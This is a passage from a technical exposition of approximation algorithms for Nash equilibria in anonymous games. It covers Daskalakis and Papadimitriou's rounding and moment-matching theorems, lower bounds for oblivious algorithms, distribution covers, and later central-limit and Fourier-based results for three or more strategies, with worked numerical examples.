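The 2007 search allows for the possibility that huge numbers of players randomise in many different ways. Daskalakis proved in 2008 that it does not have to. For every z, each two-strategy anonymous game has a well-supported equilibrium with error O(1/z) of one of two kinds:

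- At most z³ players randomise, and their probabilities are multiples of 1/z².
- Any number of players randomise, but they all use the same probability, which is a multiple of 1/(zn).

In both cases everybody else plays a pure strategy.

The proof again starts from an exact equilibrium. It first removes probabilities that are very close to 0 or 1. It rounds each probability below 1/z to either 0 or 1/z so that their sum changes by at most 1/z, as in the table with 100 players. The number of these players who choose the strategy is within 1/z of a Poisson distribution both before and after rounding. The two Poisson distributions are within 1.5/z of each other, so this step changes the distribution of that number by at most 3.5/z. The proof rounds probabilities above 1 − 1/z to 1 − 1/z or 1 in the same way.

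Each player who still randomises now has a probability between 1/z and 1 − 1/z, and so adds at least (1/z)(1 − 1/z) to the variance of the count. The next step depends on how many such players there are.

### When many players randomise

With z³ or more of them, the variance is at least z²(1 − 1/z) and the standard deviation is about z or more. The translated Poisson approximation then has an error of order 1/z. All that matters about these players is therefore the mean and variance of their count, and a group that shares one probability can reproduce both. If m′ players go with probability q, the count has the right mean and variance when m′q = Σ pᵢ and m′q² = Σ pᵢ². Solving these equations gives

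m′ = (Σ pᵢ)² / Σ pᵢ², q = Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m′ is never more than the number of players who were randomising. The remaining ones stay.

Suppose that 1,000 players go with probability 0.2 and another 1,000 with probability 0.6. The sum of their probabilities is 800 and the sum of the squares is 400, so m′ = 1,600 and q = 0.5. Let 1,600 of the players toss fair coins and the other 400 stay at home. Both counts have mean 800 and variance 400. Röllin's bound puts each within about 0.03 of the same translated Poisson distribution, and so within 0.06 of each other. (The true distance is below 0.001.)

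In practice, m′ must be a whole number and q a multiple of 1/(zn). Rounding q down by less than 1/(zn) for at most n players lowers the mean by at most 1/z, and the variance changes by at most 1 + 3/z. Both changes are small compared with a standard deviation of about z.

It does not matter which players toss coins and which stay, since all of them were indifferent in the exact equilibrium. But players who were already certain to go must keep going. The 2013 version of the theorem sometimes merges these players with those who randomise, which is harmless for approximating a distribution but in a game could make a player use a strategy she dislikes.

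### When few players randomise

With fewer than z³ randomising players, the variance may be too small for the translated Poisson approximation. Coupling alone would work if rounding moved each player's probability by at most 1/z⁴, because the total error across z³ players would then be at most 1/z. But the theorem's grid has spacing 1/z², which is much coarser, so the rounding must be done more carefully.

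The 2013 proof divides the range from 1/z to 1/2 into about z intervals of increasing lengths 1/z², 2/z², 3/z² and so on. With z = 10, the first six endpoints are 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.25. Within each interval, the proof moves every player's probability except one to an endpoint, then sets the last one to keep the total unchanged. For example, probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.24 can become 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, which keeps the total at 0.67.

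Players in the same interval have similar probabilities, so their count is close to a binomial distribution, the distribution one would get if they all shared their average probability t̄. Ehm proved that for m players the distance is at most

Σ (pᵢ − t̄)² / ((m + 1) · t̄(1 − t̄)).

In the j-th interval, probabilities differ by at most j/z², and t̄ is at least about j²/(2z²). The numerator of the bound contains a factor of j²/z⁴ and the denominator a factor of roughly j²/z², so the bound is of order 1/z² for every j. The intervals can therefore get longer towards 1/2, and about z of them are enough.

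The distribution of the count within each interval is close to the same binomial distribution before and after rounding, so rounding changes it by at most 16/z². Over all the intervals, these changes total at most 16/z. The one leftover player in each interval may still have a probability that isn't a multiple of 1/z², and rounding all of these players' probabilities to such multiples adds at most another 1/z. The same bounds apply to players with probabilities above 1/2, so the total change is at most 34/z.

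Adding the 7/z from the first step gives a distance of at most 41/z. A distance of 0.05 guarantees payoff comparisons to within 0.1, and the bound reaches 0.05 at z = 820. The limit z³ is then about 550 million players, so any game of realistic size would fall under the proof's case where few players randomise. But the constants come from loose estimates, and the rounding in any particular game may be far more accurate.

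### Taking n out of the exponent

Daskalakis's algorithm searches for both kinds of equilibrium because the kind a game has is not known in advance. Each search uses the same edges and flows as before.

If all the players who randomise use the same probability q, the algorithm guesses q, the number of players who randomise, and the number who go with certainty. Each count has at most n + 1 possible values and q has zn + 1, so there are on the order of n³z guesses. The flow problem for each guess involves only three mixtures, 0, q and 1. The search takes time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

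If at most z³ players randomise, the algorithm guesses how many players go for certain and how the randomising players divide themselves among the multiples of 1/z². The number of possible divisions is at most about

((z + 1) · e)^(z²), where e ≈ 2.718,

and it does not depend on n. With z of order 1/ε, this is (1/ε)^O(1/ε²), so the two searches together take time

poly(n) · (1/ε)^O(1/ε²),

where poly(n) stands for some polynomial in n. There is again a factor for the number of bits in a payoff.

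Both algorithms use essentially the same grid for a given error, since 1/z² in the new theorem corresponds to 1/z in the old one. The 2007 search may have to distribute all n players over this grid, while the 2008 search distributes at most z³ of them and gives the rest probability 0 or 1. For a million players and an error of 0.1, with all hidden constants set to 1, the number of guesses falls from about 10⁴⁴² to about 10¹⁴⁹.

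Both algorithms also work when players fall into a few types, such as students and professors at a conference, and payoffs depend on how many players of each type choose each strategy. The number of types then multiplies the exponent of the running time.

Nearly all of the remaining running time comes from the case where few players randomise. In *On Oblivious PTAS's for Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2011) kept the search for a shared probability and looked for a faster way to handle this case. The 2008 search handles it by trying every way of spreading up to z³ players over the grid, even though many of these arrangements produce almost the same distribution of counts.

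## How does matching moments make the search faster?

The searches of 2007 and 2008 try the same candidates in every game with the same number of players. They use the payoffs only to test whether a candidate's mixtures can be assigned to the players. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou call such algorithms oblivious. In work first published in 2009, they proved that an oblivious algorithm that also handles a few player types needs time exponential in a power of 1/ε. They then found a much faster, non-oblivious algorithm. It guesses a short list of sums that nearly determine the distribution of the count, then uses the payoffs to find mixtures with those sums.

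### Choosing candidates in advance

An oblivious algorithm may go through a fixed list of candidates or draw them at random from a fixed distribution. For anonymous games, it may still use the payoffs to assign a candidate's mixtures to players.

If candidates had to specify which player uses which strategy, every oblivious algorithm would be slow for a trivial reason. Suppose each player has one strategy that always gives a payoff of 1 and another that always gives 0. There are 2ⁿ such games, depending on which strategy is better for each player, and no two share an ε-well-supported equilibrium for any ε below 1. A list of fully assigned profiles would therefore need 2ⁿ entries. If candidates leave the assignment open, n + 1 entries are enough, one for each possible number of players who choose the first strategy.

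Oblivious algorithms work very well in some two-player games. Suppose each strategy has at most s non-zero payoffs against the opponent's k strategies, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If both players choose uniformly at random, every strategy has an expected payoff within s/k of zero, so neither player can gain more than 2s/k by switching. When k is large, an oblivious algorithm needs to try only this one candidate, even though finding a nearly exact equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete.

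In two-player games generally, no oblivious algorithm is a PTAS. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this with games in which the first player has k strategies but only a set S of about log₂ k of them are any good. The second player picks half of S. If the first player's choice is in that half, she earns 1, and otherwise the second player does. The first player must spread her choices almost evenly over S, because otherwise the second player would pick the half that she uses least. Different sets S therefore lead to different approximate equilibria, and an oblivious algorithm must try at least about

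k^((0.8 − 34ε) · log₂ k)

candidates on average. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* later strengthened this bound.

### Games with prescribed equilibria

The lower bound for anonymous games uses a game that forces each of m players to go with a probability close to a chosen target. Let pᵢ be player i's target and μ the sum of all the targets. If player i stays, she earns (μ − pᵢ)/m. If she goes, she earns 1/m for each other player who goes. When the others follow their targets, μ − pᵢ of them go on average, so she is indifferent and the targets form an equilibrium.

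On its own, this game has other equilibria. If everybody stays, going pays nothing, and if everybody goes, going pays as much as it ever can. Two extra players, B and C, remove these equilibria:

- B prefers to go if the average number of the m players who go is noticeably above μ, and C prefers to go if it is noticeably below μ. Otherwise both stay, and the payoffs above apply.
- If B goes and C stays, a player who goes loses a small amount δ, slightly more than ε, and one who stays earns nothing. Everybody then prefers to stay, so the average could not have been above μ.
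- If C goes and B stays, staying costs δ and going costs nothing. Everybody then prefers to go, so the average could not have been below μ.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that in every ε-well-supported equilibrium of this game, each player's probability is within about 7m²ε of her target. (Payoffs here run from −1 to 1, which affects only the constants.)

If m is about 1/ε^(1/3), the possible deviation is about 7ε^(1/3). Targets spaced 15ε^(1/3) apart are then far enough from each other that one can tell from any approximate equilibrium how many players had each target. Every way of dividing the m players among these targets gives a different game, and no two of the games share an approximate equilibrium, even after reordering the players. Each candidate can solve at most one game in the family, so an oblivious algorithm needs at least as many candidates as there are games, which is

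2^Ω(1/ε^(1/3)).

With an error of one millionth, for example, there are 100 players and six possible targets (0.15, 0.30 and so on up to 0.90), which makes about 97 million games. With an error of one billionth, there are about 10¹⁰⁵ games.

B and C affect the other players differently from everyone else, so the game has three player types. The theorem applies to algorithms that can handle three types, including those of 2007 and 2008. It does not rule out a faster oblivious algorithm for ordinary anonymous games with two strategies. There is also a wide gap between the theorem's lower bound, which has 1/ε^(1/3) in the exponent, and the running time of Daskalakis's 2008 algorithm, which has 1/ε².

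An algorithm that uses the payoffs could solve any game in this family immediately. It could compute μ from B's payoff table and μ − pᵢ from what player i earns by staying, then subtract the second from the first to get her target, pᵢ. The lower bound holds only for algorithms that choose their candidates before seeing the payoffs.

### Two crowds with the same moments

The family shows that anonymous games can have a huge number of different equilibria, but a player cares only about the distribution of the count. The moments of a list of probabilities can describe that distribution much more briefly. Here, the first moment is the sum of the probabilities, the second is the sum of their squares, and in general the ℓ-th moment is

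p₁^ℓ + p₂^ℓ + … + pₙ^ℓ.

The first moment is the average number of players who go, and the first moment minus the second is the variance of that number. Statisticians usually define the ℓ-th moment of a random number X as the average of X^ℓ. Either definition works here, because two lists have the same first d power sums exactly when their counts have the same first d moments in the usual sense.

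Consider three groups of three players:

| Probabilities of going | 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second moment | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Third moment | 0.342 | 0.378 | 0.192 |
| Chance that nobody goes | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.216 |
| Chance that one goes | 0.470 | 0.506 | 0.432 |
| Chance that two go | 0.320 | 0.284 | 0.288 |
| Chance that all three go | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
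| Distance from the first group | 0 | 0.048 | 0.070 |

The second group shares two moments with the first, and the total variation distance between their counts is 0.048. The third group shares only one, and its distance from the first is 0.07.

If we halve all the probabilities, the improvement is larger. The groups 0.05, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.1, 0.15, 0.35 still share two moments, and the distance between them is 0.006. The group in which everyone goes with probability 0.2 shares only one moment with them, and its distance from the first group is 0.022.

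Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that each additional shared moment lowers the guaranteed distance by a factor of about √2. Suppose two lists of n probabilities agree in their first d moments, and none of the probabilities is above 1/2. Then, in the final version of the theorem, the distance between their counts is at most

13 · (d + 1)^(1/4) · 2^(−(d+1)/2).

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou also proved the same bound when every probability is at least 1/2. The bound is useless for d below 8, where it is at least 1, but 20 shared moments guarantee a distance below 0.02, and 30 guarantee one below 0.0007. The bound does not depend on the number of players.

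The moment theorem doesn't require the small probabilities or large variance that the Poisson approximations behind the earlier algorithms need. It can therefore handle the case that makes the 2008 search slow, in which few players randomise.

### Why the distance falls so fast

The proof starts from the binomial distribution in which all n players go with the average probability p̄, and adds corrections for the differences between players. A formula due to Roos gives the corrections exactly:

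Pr(m players go) = α₀D₀(m) + α₁D₁(m) + … + αₙDₙ(m).

D₀ is the binomial distribution and α₀ is 1. For larger ℓ, D_ℓ is a multiple of the binomial's ℓ-th derivative with respect to p̄, so it depends only on n and p̄. The coefficients α_ℓ contain everything else about the players. Each α_ℓ is the sum, over all groups of ℓ players, of the product of their deviations pᵢ − p̄.

In the table, p̄ is 0.4 for all three groups. The first group's deviations are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which give

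- α₁ = −0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0,
- α₂ = (−0.3)(0.1) + (−0.3)(0.2) + (0.1)(0.2) = −0.07,
- α₃ = (−0.3)(0.1)(0.2) = −0.006.

For the second group, the coefficients are 0, −0.07 and 0.006. Only α₃ differs from the first group, by 0.012. With three players, D₃ is −1, 3, −3 and 1 for zero, one, two and three people going. Multiplying these by 0.012 gives absolute differences of 0.012, 0.036, 0.036 and 0.012. Half their sum is 0.048, as in the table.

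The same cancellation happens in general. Reordering the players does not change α_ℓ, and any polynomial of degree ℓ that is unchanged by reordering is a function of the first ℓ power sums. If two lists have the same first d moments, their coefficients up to α_d are equal, so the counts can differ only through the later terms.

It remains to show that the later terms are small. Their total size is at most a constant times (d + 1)^(1/4) · θ^((d+1)/2), where

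θ = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / (n · p̄(1 − p̄)).

The ratio θ is never larger than the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities on the list. When all the probabilities are at most 1/2, or all are at least 1/2, θ is at most 1/2 and the bound shrinks exponentially. If some players almost never go and others almost always do, θ can be close to 1, and the bound shrinks too slowly to be useful.

The remedy is to split the players at probability 1/2 and match the moments of each half separately. At worst, the rounding errors of the two halves add up, so splitting only doubles the bound. The theorem does not apply directly to the original groups in the table, which have probabilities on both sides of 1/2, but it does apply to the halved versions.

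The rate is also essentially the best possible. *Optimal Learning via the Fourier Transform* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2015) constructs pairs of groups of d + 1 players that share d moments but are still 2^(−O(d)) apart.

### Searching over moments

By the 2008 structure theorem, it is enough to look for two kinds of equilibrium. The new algorithm searches for a single shared probability exactly as before. If that fails, there must be an equilibrium with well-supported error ε/2 in which at most z³ players randomise, using multiples of 1/z², where z is of order 1/ε. To find a profile with error at most ε, the algorithm does the following:

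1. Guess how many players always go, how many always stay, how many randomise with probability at most 1/2, and how many with probability above 1/2.
2. For each of the two randomising groups, guess the first d moments, with d of order log(1/ε).
3. For each player and each multiple of 1/z², decide whether that probability is acceptable to her. To do this, subtract her contribution from the guessed moments and find any set of probabilities for her opponents that has the remaining moments. Compute her two expected payoffs against these stand-ins, and accept the probability if it uses only strategies within 3ε/4 of her best.
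4. Give every player an acceptable probability in such a way that the totals match all the guesses. If this is impossible, go on to the next guess.

By the moment theorem, step 3 can use any stand-ins that have the same moments as the true opponents, because d is large enough that the distributions of the two counts are within ε/8 of each other. Each expected payoff is then off by at most ε/8, and the gap between the two payoffs is off by at most ε/4.

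This also explains the threshold of 3ε/4. In the equilibrium the algorithm searches for, no player uses a strategy more than ε/2 worse than her best one. With the right guesses, the gap measured against the stand-ins is at most 3ε/4, so every player's equilibrium probability passes the test. Conversely, a probability that passes has a true gap of at most 3ε/4 + ε/4 = ε, so whatever step 4 finds is an ε-well-supported equilibrium.

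### Filling in the players

Step 4 uses dynamic programming because the maximum flow method from the earlier searches does not work here. A flow can limit how many players use each mixture, but the algorithm has fixed only the sums of powers, not those numbers. The dynamic program takes the players one at a time and records every combination of totals that the players so far can produce, with a pointer back to the choice that led to it.

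Suppose three players randomise, and the guess is a first moment of 0.6 and a second moment of 0.155. Player 1 accepts 0.05 or 0.1, player 2 accepts 0.15 or 0.25, and player 3 accepts 0.3 or 0.35. After the first two players, the possible totals are:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0250 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0650 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0325 |
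| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0725 |

Player 3 contributes either 0.3 and 0.09 or 0.35 and 0.1225. Adding 0.3 and 0.09 to the second row gives the guessed totals, as does adding 0.35 and 0.1225 to the third row. The algorithm can therefore choose 0.05, 0.25 and 0.3, or 0.1, 0.15 and 0.35, which are the halved groups from before.

If player 2 refused to use 0.25, only the second choice would remain, but the guess would still succeed. An oblivious search would need both groups among its candidates, because it fixes them before checking which ones the players would accept. The moment search covers both groups with a single guess and uses the payoffs to choose between them.

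With many players, different profiles often lead to the same totals, and the table needs only one entry for all the profiles that share them. Its size therefore depends on the number of possible totals, not the number of profiles.

### Counting the guesses

Each randomising player's probability is a multiple of 1/z², so its ℓ-th power is a multiple of 1/z^(2ℓ). At most z³ players randomise, so the ℓ-th moment is at most z³. It can therefore take at most

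z³ · z^(2ℓ) = z^(2ℓ+3)

non-zero values. Multiplying these numbers together for ℓ = 1, 2, …, d gives at most

z^(5 + 7 + … + (2d+3)) = z^(d² + 4d)

guesses for the moments of one group, and the square of this for both. Since z is of order 1/ε and d is of order log(1/ε), the number of guesses is (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)). Guessing how many players always go or always stay adds a factor of about n², and the table in step 4 has a size of the same form as the number of guesses. The total running time is

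poly(n) · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)),

with the usual factor for the number of bits in a payoff. If there are several player types, their number multiplies the exponent, as in the earlier algorithms. With three types, the running time is still far below the exponential lower bound for oblivious algorithms.

Matching moments reduces the number of guesses only when the error is small. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou set d to 3 · log₂(320/ε), rounded up, which is 35 for an error of 0.1. With z = 10, the formula allows 10²⁷³⁰ guesses, far more than the roughly 10¹⁴⁹ of the 2008 search. For an error of 0.01 and z = 100, the new search has about 10⁸⁸²⁰ guesses and the old one more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰. Neither search is practical, and Daskalakis and Papadimitriou listed a practical PTAS for two strategies among their open problems.

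### How short can a list of crowds be?

The moment theorem also gives a short list of distributions that represents every possible crowd. A cover is a finite list of Poisson binomial distributions such that every other one is within ε of some distribution on the list. The 2008 structure theorem already gives a cover, but one whose size is exponential in 1/ε. Many of its entries have the same moments, and it is enough to keep one of each. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed that this leaves at most

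n² + n · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε))

distributions, and that one can construct the shorter list directly without writing out the long one.

The list is useful for games only if its distributions are themselves Poisson binomial. A Poisson or normal distribution may approximate the distribution of the count in an equilibrium, but it does not specify each player's mixed strategy.

Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the size of the cover to

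n · (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)),

which yields an algorithm for two-strategy anonymous games with running time poly(n) · (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)). They used the Fourier transform, which describes a distribution as a combination of waves. The transform of a sum of independent choices is the product of the individual transforms, so its logarithm is a sum over the players. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a polynomial of low degree approximates this logarithm well, apart from some special cases that they treat separately.

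The newer algorithm then needs to store only about log(1/ε) coefficients, each rounded to one of polynomially many values in 1/ε. The 2009 moment search instead matches its moments exactly, and the number of possible values grows with each higher moment. Rounding reduces the exponent by a factor of log(1/ε). If we set the hidden constants to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, an error of 0.01 gives a running-time factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ for the 2008 algorithm, 10⁸⁸ for the 2009 moment search and 10¹³ for the newer algorithm.

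Matching moments can fail completely when each person can add 0, 1 or 2 to the total, but the Fourier transform still works. Suppose one person always adds 1, and another adds 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both add 1 on average, but one total is always odd and the other always even, so the distance between their distributions is 1. With more people, two such totals can agree in many moments and still never take the same value. For anonymous games with more than two strategies, the count is a list of numbers instead of a single total, and *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2015) develops a version of moment matching for that case.

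No cover for two strategies can be much smaller. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that when ε is small enough and n is at least of order log(1/ε), every cover has at least

n · (1/ε)^Ω(log(1/ε))

distributions. The proof looks at groups of about log(1/ε) players. Near one particular distribution, changing the players' probabilities can move the distribution in about log(1/ε) independent directions. Along each direction there is room for a number of clearly different distributions that is polynomial in 1/ε, and multiplying these numbers together gives the bound.

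An algorithm that goes through an entire cover therefore cannot be an FPTAS. This limit does not apply to algorithms that search only some of the distributions, such as those in which every player randomises a little.

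## What changes with three or more strategies?

When there are two strategies, the number of players who chose one determines the number who chose the other. With three, knowing one of these numbers doesn't determine how the remaining players are split between the other two strategies. Rounding can therefore preserve the distribution of each number separately and still change their joint distribution.

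Suppose three regulars each pick one of three cafés, A, B and C, for lunch and again for dinner. Each has the same favourite at both meals, but her second choice changes:

| | Lunch | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 2/3, C 1/3 |
| Person 2 | C 2/3, A 1/3 | C 2/3, B 1/3 |
| Person 3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 | B 2/3, A 1/3 |

At both meals, one person goes to A with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3, so the number of people in A has the same distribution at lunch and at dinner. The same is true of B and C. But the chance of finding two people in A and one in B is 4/27 at lunch and only 2/27 at dinner, and the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the three counts is 2/9. This couldn't happen if everybody used the same mixture, because each person outside A would then be in B with the same probability, so the number in A would determine the distribution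 of the rest.

When Daskalakis and Papadimitriou extended their algorithm in 2008, another obstacle was that nobody had an approximation that worked when players used some strategies often and others rarely. Suppose 10,000 people each choose C with probability 1/10,000 and otherwise toss a coin between A and B. The number who choose C approximately follows a Poisson distribution, while the numbers who choose A and B approximately follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Versions of both approximations existed for several strategies at once, but the Poisson version fails for strategies that players use often, and the normal version fails for those they use rarely.

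### A coin toss before every choice

They avoided the problem by turning each player's choice into a series of coin tosses that ends in a choice between two strategies. For any mixed profile of n players with k strategies, and any whole number z, they proved that one can round the players' probabilities so that

- every new probability is a multiple of 1/(2ᵏz) and within O(1/z) of the old one,
- no player uses a strategy that she did not use before,
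- the distribution of the count moves by at most O(f(k) · log z / z^(1/5)), even if one leaves out any single player.

The function f(k) grows extremely fast, but the bound does not depend on n.

A player who uses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 can get the same probabilities by first tossing a fair coin. On heads, she picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. On tails, she picks B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. With more strategies, she tosses further coins. Each toss splits her remaining strategies into two sets that share at most one strategy and each hold half of the probability. For k strategies, the result is a decision tree with at most k − 1 leaves, each a choice between two strategies.

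The rounding changes only the probabilities at the leaves, which become multiples of 1/z. It works on one cluster of players at a time. Two players belong to the same cluster if their trees have the same shape and the same strategies in the same order, and if the probability of the less likely strategy at each leaf is below about z^(−2/5) for both players or above it for both. Within a cluster, the rounding changes the sum of the players' probabilities at each leaf by at most 1/z.

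Rounding does not change the coins, so we can use the same coin tosses to compare the counts before and after rounding. Every player then reaches the same leaf in both cases. The players at a leaf choose between two strategies, so the Poisson and translated Poisson approximations from the two-strategy proof apply to them.

However, the rounding preserved the sum over the whole cluster, and only a random part of the cluster reaches any one leaf. In a cluster of m players, the rounding errors at a leaf therefore no longer cancel exactly, and typically leave a total error of order √m/z. At a leaf where both strategies have probability above z^(−2/5), the standard deviation of the number of players choosing either one is at least of order √m · z^(−1/5), so the error is about z^(−4/5) standard deviations, however large m is. At a leaf with a smaller probability, the corresponding figure is about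 z^(−1/5), which gives the exponent in the theorem.

Adding the errors over all leaves and clusters gives

f(k) = 2^(3k−1) · k^(k²+1) · k!.

### Why the 2008 algorithm is impractical

The algorithm itself hardly changes: it guesses how many players use each mixture on the grid and assigns the mixtures by maximum flow. For an error of order ε, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou take z = (f(k)/ε)⁶, where the sixth power instead of the fifth absorbs the logarithm. The grid has at most (2ᵏz)ᵏ mixtures, and the number of guesses is at most n + 1 raised to the number of mixtures. The running time is therefore

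n^O(2^(k²) · (f(k)/ε)^(6k)),

with a factor for the number of bits in a payoff. This is a PTAS for every fixed k.

With three strategies, f(3) is about 9.1 × 10⁷. For an error of 0.1, with all hidden constants set to 1, z is about 5.6 × 10⁵³ and the grid has about 10¹⁰⁹ mixtures. The number of mixtures is the exponent of n in the running time. Even a game with 100 players would need more than 10¹⁰⁷⁰⁰ guesses.

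On such a fine grid, the theorem is unnecessary for games of any realistic size. Rounding each player's mixture to a nearby grid point moves the distribution of the count by at most 2n/(8z), which is below 0.05 for up to about 10⁵³ players. Much of f(3) comes from a loose bound of 3.8 million on the number of clusters, but even with only 100 clusters, z would be about 2 × 10²⁶.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou acknowledged that the exponent is unrealistic for any reasonable ε. They suggested more balanced decision trees would help, but thought a practical algorithm would need a new idea. They valued the result as evidence that a broad class of common games does not share the hardness of general games.

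Like the two-strategy algorithms, this one works when there are a few player types. Players may also belong to small "extended families" and care about particular relatives. For example, a commuter might care about the traffic on each road and whether her husband has taken the car. There is still a PTAS if each family has O(log n) members and each member cares about a bounded number of others. If families can be of any size, the problem becomes PPAD-complete, because a single family could contain all the players and anonymity would no longer restrict the game.

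### A bell curve plus a small crowd

Daskalakis, Kamath and Tzamos supplied the missing approximation seven years later, in *On the Structure, Covering, and Learning of Poisson Multinomial Distributions* (2015). They proved that the count of any crowd is within ε of the sum of two independent parts. One is a normal distribution rounded to whole numbers, and the other is the count of a small crowd whose size is polynomial in k/ε. The normal part describes the strategies that many people are mixing over, and the small crowd accounts for the rest.

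Daskalakis, De and colleagues (2016), in *A Size-Free CLT for Poisson Multinomials and its Applications*, used this to prove a new central limit theorem (CLT), a theorem about when a sum of independent choices is close to normal. Leave out the last entry of the count, which the others determine. Let σ² be the smallest variance that the remaining entries have in any direction, meaning the variance of any weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1. The distance between the count and a rounded normal distribution with the same mean and covariances is then at most

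C · k^(7/2) / σ^(1/10)

for some constant C. The theorem is useful only if σ is large. If everybody mixes between A and B and nobody goes to C, the number in C never varies, so σ is 0 and the bound gives nothing.

Valiant and Valiant had earlier proved a bound of

2.2 · (3.1 + 0.83 log n)^(2/3) · k^(4/3) / σ^(1/3),

and had asked whether the dependence on n was necessary. The new theorem removes it at the price of a much weaker dependence on σ. Suppose that there are three strategies, 10²⁰ players, and a σ of one billion. The older bound is about 0.1, while the new one is about 6 with C set to 1, which is useless for a distance that never exceeds 1. But for a fixed σ, the older bound grows without limit as players join, and the new one stays the same.

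The proof starts by splitting the count as in the 2015 theorem, with the error set so that the small crowd has about σ^(9/10) players. These players can change each entry of the count by at most σ^(9/10), while the normal part has a standard deviation of order σ in every direction. Ignoring them therefore changes the distribution by only about σ^(9/10)/σ = σ^(−1/10), apart from a power of k. The remaining normal distribution is close to the original count, so its mean and covariances must be nearly those of the count, and one can replace them with the exact values.

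### Searching with means, covariances and moments

Daskalakis and colleagues adapt the moment search for two strategies, because using a cover to guess separately what each player faces would take time exponential in n. Their algorithm guesses the mean and covariances of the part of the crowd that is close to normal, and the moments of the small crowd up to a degree of order log(1/ε). The tests and the dynamic programming work much as before, except that the algorithm must also assign each player to one of the two parts of the crowd.

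With more than two strategies, the moments must include products of probabilities for different strategies. In the café example, the sum of any power of the probabilities of going to A is the same at lunch and at dinner, and likewise for B and C. But if we multiply the square of each person's probability for A by her probability for B and add up the results, we get 4/27 at lunch and 2/27 at dinner.

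One strategy's probability always follows from the others, so the number of moments up to degree d is C(d+k−1, k−1) − 1. For d = 10, this is 10 moments with two strategies, 65 with three and 1,000 with five. The number of possible guesses grows exponentially with the number of moments, which makes extra strategies very expensive. The running time is

n^O(k²) · 2^O(k^(5k) · log^(k+2)(1/ε)).

### The Fourier method

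Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart independently obtained a similar result at about the same time in *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*. The Fourier transform of a count h is a function of k frequencies ξ₁, …, ξ_k, and its value is the average of

e^(−2πi(ξ₁h₁ + … + ξ_kh_k)).

As with two strategies, the transform is a product of one factor per player, each with absolute value at most 1. If a player plays A and B with probability 1/2 each, the absolute value of her factor is |cos(π(ξ_A − ξ_B))|. When the two frequencies differ by 0.1, this is about 0.95 for one player, but the product for 100 such players is about 0.007. When they differ by 0.2, the product is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

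The transform is therefore almost zero outside a small region, a property that Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart call sparsity. This region is smaller when the count varies more. So two crowds whose counts vary by similar amounts are close in total variation distance if their transforms nearly agree on the region.

The logarithm of the transform again has a power series whose coefficients depend on the moments. If two crowds have nearly the same low moments, their transforms nearly agree at the frequencies where they aren't negligible, so an algorithm can round the moments.

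The number of moments it needs depends on how much each player matters. Diakonikolas and colleagues first group the players by their most likely strategy. For every other strategy, they compare a player's probability of using it with √(1 + s), where s is the expected number of players in her group who use it. This is roughly the standard deviation of that number, or more when s is small. If s is 10,000, a single player's probability is at most 0.5% of it, but if s is 3, it can be as much as 25%. The players in each group then fall into three classes:

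- **Tiny shares.** Nearly all n players may be in this class, but their first two degrees of moments are enough.
- **Medium shares.** These players need moments up to a degree of order log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε), but their number has a limit that does not depend on n.
- **Large shares.** For a fixed k, there are at most on the order of log^(3/2)(1/ε) such players, few enough to round each one's probabilities separately.

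The algorithm uses dynamic programming to list every summary that the players can produce, with an example crowd for each. For each summary, it finds the mixtures each player would accept, then runs the dynamic program again using only those mixtures. If the second run reaches the same summary, the algorithm has found an approximate equilibrium.

In the 2008 search, the number of mixtures on the grid appears in the exponent of the running time, so it must stay fixed as n grows. Here the running time is polynomial in the number of mixtures, so the grid can become finer as n grows. With a spacing of ε/(10kn), ordinary rounding is accurate enough. For 100 players, three strategies and an error of 0.1, the spacing is 1/30,000 and the grid has about 450 million mixtures, compared with 10¹⁰⁹ on the 2008 grid.

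### Two covers

Both 2016 papers also construct covers of Poisson multinomial distributions. In the table, L stands for log(k/ε)/log log(k/ε), and k is at least 3.

| | Size of the cover | Time to find an ε-well-supported equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | n^O(k) · 2^O(k^(5k) · log^(k+2)(1/ε)) | n^O(k²) · 2^O(k^(5k) · log^(k+2)(1/ε)) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | n^O(k²) · (1/ε)^(O(kL)^(k−1)) | n^O(k³) · (k/ε)^(O(k³L)^(k−1)) |

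For any fixed k, all four expressions are polynomial in n and quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. The cover from the central limit theorem grows more slowly with n, but the Fourier cover grows more slowly as ε shrinks. With three strategies, the exponent of 1/ε is of order log⁴(1/ε) for the central limit theorem cover and (log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))² for the Fourier cover.

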